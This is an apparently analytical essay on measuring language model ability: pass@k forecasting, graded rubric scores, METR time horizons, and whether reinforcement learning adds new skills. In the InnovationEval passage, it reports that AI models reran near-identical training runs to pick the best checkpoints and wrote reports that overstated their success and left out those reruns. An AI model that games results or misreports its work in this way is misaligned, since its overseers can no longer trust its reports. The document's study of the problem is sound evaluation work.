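At large k, whether an easy problem has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75 makes almost no difference, since the model will solve it either way. Kazdan and colleagues therefore put most of the samples into hard problems. At each step, their procedure finds the problems with the fewest passes so far and samples the one with the fewest attempts among them. In practice, it tries every problem once, then cycles through the unsolved ones, and returns to the solved ones to look for a second pass only when every problem has one.

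Stopping on a pass biases the simple pass rate, as in PassUntil. It doesn't bias this fit in the same way, because the choice of which problem to sample depends only on earlier results. That choice multiplies the likelihood by the same factor for every α and β, so it can't change which values fit best.

Kazdan and colleagues also calculated the best allocation for someone who already knew every p and could draw many samples. The number of samples for a problem should be proportional to the square root of p · (1 − p)^(2k − 1). That number is highest at p = 1/(2k), which is 0.0005 for k = 1,000. A problem with that p should get about 3,000 times as many samples as one with p = 0.01. A problem with p = 0 should get none, because its result is certain. The practical procedure instead keeps sampling impossible problems, because it can't distinguish them from hard ones.

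Meir and colleagues arrived at nearly the same procedure for a different purpose, solving as many problems as possible on a fixed budget. Their method, Reset-and-Discard, gives each unsolved problem one attempt per round and drops it once solved. On SWE-bench Lite, it reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than working on each issue until it was solved. That is a weak baseline, because a single impossible issue would use up the rest of the budget.

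The rounds also give a simple estimate of the exponent α. If p starts with a beta distribution with parameters α and β, then p among the problems still unsolved after n rounds has a beta distribution with parameters α and β + n. The model solves an average share α/(α + β + n) of these problems in the next round. Dividing the number of unsolved problems by the number solved in the next round therefore gives about (α + β + n)/α, which is linear in n with slope 1/α. For Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, 15 rounds gave α = 0.34, the same as the exponent measured from pass@k at high k.

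### A test on code and mathematics

To test their forecasts, Kazdan and colleagues used existing results with 10,000 samples per problem, including those of Brown and colleagues on CodeContests and MATH. They treated pass@k calculated from all the samples as the truth, then gave each forecasting method a budget of 10,000 samples for the whole benchmark. For 128 problems, that is about 78 samples per problem, or less than 1% of the full data.

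On both benchmarks, the beta-binomial forecast was the most accurate at values of k too large to measure directly within the budget. The fitted line was the least accurate, and Schaeffer and colleagues' method gave forecasts that were too low at large k. In further tests on MATH with different budgets, the beta-binomial method had the smallest error for nearly every k up to 1,000.

This is good evidence for the combined method, but it doesn't show how much the sampling procedure contributed, because the competing methods spread their samples evenly. Kazdan and colleagues say that they couldn't easily isolate the procedure's effect on the real data. In a simulation with uniform p, 64 problems and only 256 samples in total, the procedure reduced the typical error in pass@1,000 from 0.4 to 0.2 percentage points. But the uniform distribution is itself a beta distribution, so the fit already had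 the right form. The true score was also about 99.9%, so even the smaller error was larger than the share of problems left unsolved.

Even 10,000 samples per problem are too few to reliably measure a p below about 0.0001. The test therefore shows that the method can forecast the full experiment, but it doesn't show what would happen with a million attempts.

### Problems that no number of attempts will solve

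A beta distribution gives no weight to p = 0. Under this assumption every problem has some chance of success, and the forecast of pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. If a share π₀ of the problems is impossible, then

pass@k = (1 − π₀) · (pass@k on the other problems),

and the score can never exceed 1 − π₀.

Kazdan and colleagues consider a benchmark in which half the problems have p = 0.3 and the other half are impossible. Its pass@k levels off at 50%. A beta distribution with α = 0.7 and β = 3.97 has the same mean and variance of p, and therefore the same pass@1 (15%) and pass@2 (25.5%). With two samples per problem, the expected shares of problems with zero, one and two passes are the same under both distributions, so no statistical method could tell them apart. But under the beta distribution, pass@1,000 would be 98%.

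More samples help in this example because the two groups are very different. After 20 attempts, fewer than one in 1,000 of the easy problems would still be unsolved. Long runs of failures on the other problems would therefore be strong evidence against the first fit. Refitting the beta distribution with these results can move α towards zero, which implies many nearly impossible problems. At α = 0.1, halving the unsolved share takes 1,024 times as many attempts, so the curve can look flat over any range an evaluator is likely to test. In their simulation, forecasts of pass@1,000 quickly approached the true value when the procedure concentrated on unsolved problems, but stayed too high for longer when it sampled all problems equally.

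Real benchmarks rarely have such a clear gap, and without one, it may be infeasible to draw enough samples. For example, two models might each solve 103 of 128 problems easily, but on each of the other 25, model A's chance of success per attempt is p = 0 and model B's is p = 0.000001. With 10,000 attempts per problem, there is a 78% chance that B also fails every attempt on all 25, so its results on them match A's. With a million attempts per problem, A would still score 80%, but B would score about 93%.

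A model can represent a ceiling if it allows for impossible problems, and Kazdan and colleagues also fitted a version that assigns a positive probability to p = 0. The estimated height of the ceiling still depends on the assumed distribution of the other problems, because a larger share of impossible problems and a larger share with tiny p can produce the same failures. In Meir and colleagues' plot, impossible problems would make the straight line bend upwards. However, the bend would become visible only when the model was solving few problems per round, so the points would be noisy.

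A model sampled at a positive temperature, with no restriction on which tokens it can choose, gives some probability to every program that fits within its length limit. Brown and colleagues point out that unlimited sampling would then achieve perfect coverage. This is true even of a model that picks tokens uniformly at random, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that model would write a particular 100-token program about once in 10^470 attempts. A practical ceiling on coverage therefore depends on the number of attempts, and a forecast should state the largest k for which the evaluator expects the ceiling to hold.

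Some problems go unsolved because of mistakes in the benchmark. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct 10,000 attempts at each of 128 GSM8K school mathematics problems, and the only problem it never solved had a wrong reference answer. They also ran known correct solutions against the tests for 122 CodeContests problems, and for 35 of these, at least one correct solution failed. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that broke the problem's rules. A model may still produce the expected output by chance, so p can be tiny without being zero. With such problems included, the fitted tail of the distribution partly reflects mistakes in the benchmark, and an evaluator can learn more by reading the unsolved problems than by drawing another 10,000 samples.

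## Graded scores for long software tasks

Drawing thousands of samples per problem is practical for short functions, but not when each attempt takes hours of work in a code repository. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs each model six times on each of its software tasks, about 1,000 runs in total. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, including restarts after technical failures and checks for cheating. Running each of METR's 228 tasks 10,000 times, PassUntil's limit on HumanEval, would require over two million runs.

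Six runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that fails all six could still have a success probability as high as 39% (the 95% upper bound). Zeros are also common, because a change to a repository often counts as a success only if all the hidden tests pass. A patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks one older feature scores zero. Evaluators have therefore turned to scores that give credit for parts of a task, compare the result with a human's, or measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person.

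### Rubrics and milestones

A rubric lists what a good piece of work should contain and gives points for each item. Milestones are similar but mark stages of the work, such as reproducing a bug or getting the program to build. If item j is worth w_j points and a run earns a share x_j of them, then

score = Σ w_j x_j / Σ w_j.

Unlike the share of tests passed, this score can cover work that automatic tests cannot check, and the evaluator can give more points to the most important items.

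The research group Epoch AI used rubrics to measure how much of its own staff's work AI could do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the study covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. These tasks are broader than programming, but a rubric for software works the same way. With only 11 tasks, a model's average score is imprecise. If its scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average would be 7.5 points.

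Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, had earlier tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task he set. The difference between that zero and the 65% can't show how fast models improved, because the tasks were different and the 65% is a share of rubric points, not of tasks completed.

Milestones can show progress long before a model finishes a whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps that must be done in order, each counted as a milestone, and an agent completes each step it reaches with probability q. On average, the agent completes a fraction (q + q² + … + q^10)/10 of the milestones, and it finishes the task with probability q^10.

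| Success rate per step | Milestones reached | Task finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 35.7% | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 58.6% | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 76.2% | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 94.7% | 90.4% |

The milestone score clearly separates the first two agents with only six runs each, even though the agent in the first row would almost never finish. But the evaluator's weights partly determine the shape of the curve. An agent that always completes nine steps and never the tenth scores 90% if all steps count equally, and 50% if the last step carries half the points. Adding a few easy early milestones would raise the scores of weak models and make the later rise look gentler. A smooth trend in a rubric score is therefore weak evidence of gradual capability gains unless the evaluator fixed the items and weights before seeing the results, and it is more convincing if it remains when the weights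 change.

### Gain relative to a human solution

Some tasks have no natural finish, such as making a training method work better. An evaluator can then compare the agent's improvement with a human's:

relative gain = (M − B) / (H − B),

where B is the score of the starting method, H is the score of the human's improved method and M is the score of the agent's. If the starting method scores 50, the human's scores 60 and the agent's scores 51.5, the agent has achieved 15% of the human gain.

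Epoch AI's InnovationEval applies graded scoring to AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) and a summary of the same name (Owen and Bye, 2026) describe the evaluation. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for post-training, the later stages of a language model's training. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

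Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's figure was 35% on a more generous count. Sol's method slowed training considerably, so the lower figure compares the methods after similar running times, and it excludes gains that didn't come from the method itself. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to.

The gains that Owen and Bye left out came from rerunning almost identical training runs and keeping the best results. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In a hypothetical case, suppose the human gain is 10 points and the final score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs of the starting method would beat that method's average by about 1.5 points, so choosing the best run would appear to achieve 15% of the human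 gain without any improvement to the method.

Both models' write-ups also made the work look more successful than it was. They explained in detail mechanisms that had little effect and barely acknowledged earlier work. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both write-ups would have earned credit on a rubric item such as "reports an improvement over the starting method." An item such as "the grader reproduces the improvement in a new run" would have been much harder to satisfy, but checking it requires another training run. METR has the same problem with automatically scored tasks. It uses language models and keyword searches to look for signs of cheating in its runs, then has people review the suspicious ones. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole instead of using an automatic score.

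Relative gain only shifts and rescales the underlying score, so it doesn't smooth the results by itself. InnovationEval covers only one human invention and two models, so it has no trend to examine yet. A trend will be hard to build because each comparison works only for models trained before the human method became public. Owen and Bye found that newer models had apparently memorised details of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO, but still didn't match the original. Each new generation of models may therefore need a new human result for comparison, and some of these will be harder to match than others.

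### Task length and the logistic curve

METR estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model is as likely to fail as to succeed. To measure a task's length, METR times software engineers attempting it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks had no usable times, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

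METR then fits a curve to each model's results. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task, σ is the logistic function, and h and β are constants fitted separately for each model. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are therefore (h/t)^β. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

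The table shows the predicted success rates for a model with a 50% horizon of two hours, using two values of the slope β.

| Human time | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 20% |

The 80% horizon is 30 minutes with the steeper curve and 7.5 minutes with the shallower one. Both figures measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

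METR estimates h and β by maximum likelihood, giving each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. To get error bars, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and runs from the data and refits the curve each time.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have a much higher or lower than even chance of completing a particular two-hour task. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If the fitted curves gave the right probability for every task and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Adding tasks would therefore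 provide more information than repeating the same ones.

### Is the exponential trend built in?

The horizons have grown exponentially with release date. From GPT-2 onwards they doubled every 196 days, about seven months, and METR (2026) got exactly the same figure after replacing most of the later estimates with ones from a larger set of tasks. Recent progress may have been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot.

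The fitting procedure doesn't produce this growth. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it doesn't use release dates, so the horizons could have stayed flat or jumped. METR has also found roughly exponential trends in other kinds of work, although the horizons differ greatly. For example, METR (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software.

A smooth trend in time horizons isn't evidence that models learn individual tasks gradually, because averaging over many tasks smooths the trend, just as it smooths ordinary benchmark scores.

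How much improvement each doubling of the horizon represents depends on how difficulty is assumed to rise with task length. METR's formula treats every tenfold increase in human time as an equal increase in difficulty for the model. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this with a flexible curve fitted to the same data, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it takes to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Their curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line did on all 12 of their measures, mostly because of its predictions for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The choice of curve matters less for current models, whose horizons are well past that range. But difficulty could flatten or steepen again for longer tasks, and a straight-line fit wouldn't show it.

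When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's general ability from the pass/fail results and rescaled it, they got almost exactly METR's horizons. This suggests that METR's plot tracks ability well, but the conversion of ability into hours is less certain. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calls the logistic curve a convenient form, not a description of how models fail. On its mathematics problems, a curve in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take ranked the models in much the same order.

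Errors in the human times also affect the horizons more than the trend. If every recorded time were double the true value, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the times were treated and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend would also be wrong if stronger engineers tended to attempt the harder tasks, which the analysis couldn't rule out. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and progress would look slower than it was.

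### Estimates near the ceiling

The horizon becomes hard to measure when a model can do most of the tasks. METR's March 2026 analysis estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, whereas earlier estimates had error bars of about a factor of two each way. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is far outside the range tested.

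In this range, the choice of curve affects the estimated horizon as much as some real improvements would. METR changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, which raises predicted success on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Some of the other curves METR considered reasonable lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

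A few tasks can also produce an apparent jump. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, which dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks whose details were public. Nearly all of the drop came from excluding RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. Still, the plot appeared to show a large general advance in software ability, when much of the gain came from a few optimisation problems. The web post *how to game the metr plot* made a similar complaint about 2025, when the best models' horizons fell between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks.

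Noise in the longest human times probably also pushes the estimates up, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too long by chance. METR's rough correction would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the plot, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. One such task was to design new evaluations for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks make it possible to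 measure more capable models, but more of the scoring depends on human judgment, since automatic tests can't measure the quality of a research plan.

### OpenAI's internal research tasks

A company can record how agents do on the tasks its staff give them, instead of designing tasks to test them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

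We can compare these two shares without a logistic curve because both refer to the same range of lengths. Converting them into time horizons does require a curve, and the result depends heavily on its slope, β. The odds of success rose 2.85-fold. With β = 1, the horizon would also have grown 2.85-fold, doubling every 4.6 months. With β = 0.5, it would have grown about 8-fold, doubling every 2.3 months.

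The choice of tasks could also have changed over the seven months. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If researchers gave the agents only these two kinds of work, and the success rate on each stayed the same, raising the share of training-run checks from 20% to 60% would raise overall success from 36% to 57%. But researchers who come to trust an agent may give it harder problems, and its measured success would then understate its improvement. Repeating a fixed set of tasks each month would separate changes in ability from changes in the choice of tasks, though the set would be less like the work people delegate.

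Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the company data to argue that METR's plot badly overstates what agents can do in practice. He calculates that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's measurements are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. The comparison is a useful warning against reading a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of ordinary work. But Naam derived the longer horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than taking them directly from METR, and they depend on extrapolation into the range where METR considers its own estimates unreliable.

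Comparing horizons at 80% also exaggerates differences between the kinds of task. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while a researcher's request may be vague, or impossible with the data available. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

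## What pass rates show about latent ability

Codex-12B wrote a correct program for HumanEval's string-rotation problem about once in 200 attempts. For someone who wants one working program, that is a failure. Whether the model still "has the ability" depends on which of three claims we mean:

- A correct program is possible: the model gives it a probability above zero.
- The ability is latent: someone can bring it out by selecting among samples, improving the prompt or training the model lightly.
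- The ability is reliable: the model writes a correct program nearly every time.

A single passing sample, if inspection confirms it is correct, proves that the model can produce a correct program. Establishing reliability takes many passes, and pass^k and Cover@τ measure reliability directly. Latent ability is harder to measure because it concerns what the model would do if someone put in more effort.

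A nonzero chance of writing a correct program is little evidence of ability, because with unrestricted sampling even a model that picks tokens at random could eventually write any short program. Common sampling settings restrict the choice of tokens. For example, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95% and drops the rest. Suppose the correct program needs a token with a probability of 3% where another token has 96%. Top-p sampling drops the needed token, so the model can never produce that program, however many samples we draw. Without the cutoff, the same model might succeed 3% of the time.

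Chen, Tworek and colleagues used a standard close to latent ability when discussing Codex's abilities. They counted a model as capable of a task if it could perform the task after prompt engineering, or after fine-tuning on much less data than was used in pretraining. This standard does not set an exact limit on the amount of fine-tuning.

### From a rare success to a latent ability

Anyone who infers latent ability from a rare pass assumes that the tests are sound, that the model passes more often than blind guessing would, and that the rare success is usable.

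Weak tests do most harm when true successes are rare, but an evaluator with only a handful of passes can read them all.

Pass rates should be compared with a baseline for guessing. If a problem has M possible answers and a model picks among them uniformly at random, pass@k is 1 − (1 − 1/M)^k. With 30 possible answers, guessing succeeds 3.3% of the time with one attempt, 29% with ten and 97% with 100. Real models don't guess uniformly, so a better baseline is measured on the model itself, for example by how often it answers correctly when it must reply immediately, without reasoning.

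A success is usable if someone can pick it out or train on it. A programmer with good tests can run 1,000 programs and keep one that passes. Training on rare successes is harder. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes a group of N answers to each problem, and the update depends on differences in reward within the group. The model therefore learns only from groups that mix passes and failures. The chance of a mixed group is

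1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N.

If each sample passes with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one passing sample is 56% at p = 0.05 but 1.6% at p = 0.001. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) estimates that a problem with p = 0.001 may need groups of 10,000 or more for stable training.

In one study, researchers raised a model's pass rate on hard mathematics problems before starting reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the model, which had 0.5 billion parameters, on several worked solutions to each problem, and used a problem for reinforcement learning only once the model solved it at least 5% of the time. Accuracy on 200 held-out problems rose from 2.6% to 14.2%, compared with 3.5% when reinforcement learning was applied directly to the original model. However, a larger model had written some of the solutions, so part of the gain came from what the model was taught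 rather than from ability it already had.

### Do trained models solve anything new?

The main test of these premises comes from a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks the answers. This training has greatly raised single-attempt scores in mathematics and code. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the trained models could solve any problems that their starting models couldn't.

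They compared the two with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models led when k was small, but the starting models caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues won a runner-up best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for this work. One of their experiments followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on 821 held-out mathematics problems:

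| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. Over the next 300 steps, the model gained 3.2 points on pass@1 and lost 4.4 on pass@256.

The code results followed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues compared Coder-R1, a model that other researchers had trained on 12,000 programming problems, with its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems. For a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, they list the ones that each model solved at least once. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, with 19 in common, so training lost four problems and gained one. If gains and losses were equally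 likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 38% of the time. The list is therefore poor evidence that training narrowed the model's range, and better evidence that training added very little to it.

To test whether the solutions themselves were new, the researchers measured how likely the trained model's answers were under the starting model, using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. On two competition problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities typical of the starting model's own more likely answers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because it covers only two problems and because averaging over tokens can hide a single very unlikely one. Suppose the starting model gives a probability of one in a million to one decisive token in a 1,000-token answer. The perplexity would be only 1.4% higher than if that token were certain, but the starting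 model would produce the answer a million times less often.

The trained model's lower coverage is partly due to its less varied outputs. When the researchers raised its temperature until its outputs were as varied as the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the starting model's. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, beat its starting model at every k. Pass@k can therefore show when training expands what a model can solve.

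### Guessing the answer

Large values of k make guessing a serious concern in mathematics. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With 1,024 attempts per problem, uniform guessing would solve about 64% of the problems, or roughly 19 of the 30 from 2024. Yue and colleagues list 23 that the starting model solved and 19 that the trained model solved, so the raw counts are weak evidence about reasoning.

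The researchers checked in two ways whether correct answers were just lucky guesses. They removed 12 problems that the starting model could occasionally answer without writing out any reasoning, and the two models' curves for the other 18 still crossed. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On a set of school problems, the starting model solved 25 of these and gave at least one valid argument for 24, while the trained model did so for 23 of the 25 it solved. On the filtered AIME problems, the counts were five out of six for the starting model, leaving out an ambiguous case, and four out of six for the trained one. These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that most of the starting models' rare successes were lucky guesses.

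*Beyond Pass@k* illustrates the objection with a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 values. The starting model reached 100% with 8,192 attempts per problem, but a uniform guesser would do practically as well with a few hundred. On a harder version of the set, the starting model again led at large k. Its Cover@τ, the share of problems with p of at least τ, was strong only for τ below 0.01 and fell sharply by 0.025. If the harder version has about as many possible answers, even 0.025 is below the 3.3% success rate of uniform guessing. Much of the starting model's lead would then come from problems that it solved less often than a guesser would.

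Averaged over the harder versions of five kinds of problem, the starting model had a Cover@0.2 of 14.9% and a Cover@0.8 of 1.1%. The best of the trained models scored 33.6% and 23.3%. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Yue and colleagues, who also found that training makes correct answers more frequent. Yue and colleagues mostly measure whether a model can solve a problem at all in many samples (large k), while Cover@τ at high τ measures whether it solves the problem reliably. The Cover@τ results also suggest that success at large k can show almost nothing about ability when there are few possible answers to guess from.

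*Beyond Pass@k* also describes CoT-Pass@k, a stricter metric from Wen and colleagues that counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Wen and colleagues attribute the trained models' apparent loss of ability to pass@k itself. CoT-Pass@k excludes lucky answers directly, but it requires judging the reasoning, and errors in those judgments matter most when real successes are rare.

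### Guessing a program

Yue and colleagues argue that a guessed program almost never passes all of a problem's unit tests, which would make pass@k more trustworthy for code than for mathematics. If a problem has 20 separate yes-or-no tests, a program that answers each at random passes them all about once in a million attempts. Tests that expect numbers or strings are even harder to pass by guessing.

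But a program can pass without guessing each answer separately. Suppose the task is to make up an amount of money with as few coins as possible. A program that always takes the largest coin that fits is right for many sets of coins. But if the coins are worth 1, 3 and 4 and the amount is 6, it uses three coins (4, 1 and 1) instead of two (3 and 3). If no test includes such a case, the program passes. It isn't a blind guess, but it doesn't solve the problem either. So for code, the objection about guessing is mostly an objection to weak tests.

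An evaluator can estimate how often code passes a problem's tests by luck by running programs that the model wrote for other problems with the same input format. If one in 10,000 of these programs passes, a success rate near 0.0001 on the problem is no evidence of ability. Strong tests should make lucky passes far rarer, so that even a rare pass is some evidence of ability. The model may still have memorised the solution in training, which rewording or slightly altering the problem can help to detect.

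### How solid the crossovers are

Both sides of the dispute assumed that the pass@k curves really cross. *When PASS@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested this. Estimates for neighbouring values of k come from the same samples, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that one curve starts above the other and ends below it. Yang instead computed error bands that cover the whole curve, and accepted a crossover only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some k and significantly behind at some larger k.

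Of nine public models tested with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one met this standard, narrowly, and its result didn't hold after a correction for testing several models. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used, all of which showed a visible crossover. Many of these tests had little power, so a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a crossover. For one model, Yang estimates that the test would miss a real crossover of the observed size about 80% of the time, even with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each.

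Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 competition problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens, removing any problems that overlapped with one of the training sets. The table gives each trained model's lead over its starting model, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Crossover established |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
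| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | No |

So the crossover is real for some models, though small, and it isn't a general law of reinforcement learning.

For both 1.5-billion-parameter models, the loss at k = 128 comes from 33 problems that the starting model solved at least once and the trained model never did. By subtraction, each trained model also solved about a dozen that its starting model never solved. Problems that looked equally hard before training could have very different pass rates afterward. For example, the starting model solved two AIME problems 14 times each in 128 attempts, but after ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never.

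These results directly test the claim that rare successes are usable. The starting model solved 27 of the competition problems exactly once in 128 attempts. After training, DeepScaleR never solved 59% of them, and ProRL never solved 44%. On the rest, the median success rate rose sevenfold, but only to about 5.5%. These figures overstate the losses, because a problem with a true pass rate of 1/128 has a 37% chance of showing no pass in 128 new attempts even if nothing has changed. Still, a single success was a poor predictor of whether ordinary training would make a problem reliably solvable.

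On the 33 lost problems, the trained models almost always finished and gave a clearly marked answer, so neither formatting nor the token limit explains the failures. They tended to repeat one wrong answer. Yang tested whether ProRL could solve nine problems it persistently failed if its reasoning began with text from one of the starting model's correct solutions. It never succeeded with up to 128 tokens of that text, and it succeeded in 44 of 256 attempts with 4,096 tokens. Reinforcement learning had apparently suppressed an ability that the network showed before training, and even a long excerpt from a correct solution restored little of it.

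To see how large the effect gets, Yang trained four versions of one model with GRPO and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts each. The four versions fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer problems. A version trained on worked solutions ended up solving 24 more than the starting model. The debate about large k therefore concerns well under 1% of the problems, while the GRPO version that Yang examined most closely had gained 23 points at k = 1.

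### Skills that training seems to add

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested hadn't trained for long enough or on the right tasks. ProRL extended reinforcement learning over many kinds of problem, and reports that the trained model learned letter puzzles on which the starting model did badly. Yang's results show that longer training doesn't prevent a crossover on competition mathematics, but they don't contradict the claim about puzzles.

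The clearest case for a new skill comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a small programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of problems, the model must write a program that accepts every tape containing a given colour sequence. The language was new, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems with 128 attempts at each.

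When reinforcement learning rewarded only full passes, the model did not improve, because no program passed every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed gave the model something to learn from, but progress stalled after about 100 steps with a full-pass rate below 0.01%. Sun and colleagues then used this partial credit only as a warm-up before rewarding full passes. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed rapidly, and the final model solved the whole test set. Partial credit was essential here but gave no lasting benefit in Li, Liu and colleagues' experiments, probably because their models already passed often enough to learn without it.

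Neither the original zero nor the simple method's failure proves that the ability was absent. If the researchers drew 128 programs for each of the 100 test problems, the average p could still have been about 0.02%. Each training step used 768 programs, so a p of 0.01% would have produced about one pass every 13 steps, too few to learn from easily.

It seems wrong to call the skill latent, though it might qualify by the Codex paper's standard because the training set had only 742 problems, a negligible amount of data beside pretraining. During the 450-step plateau alone, the model wrote about 345,000 programs, each graded by tests. More of the information came from those test results than from the problem texts, so the amount of training data is a poor guide to whether training taught an ability or brought out an existing one. The speed of the change is a better clue. If a few examples are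 enough, the model probably had most of the skill already, whereas hundreds of steps of trial and error look more like learning.

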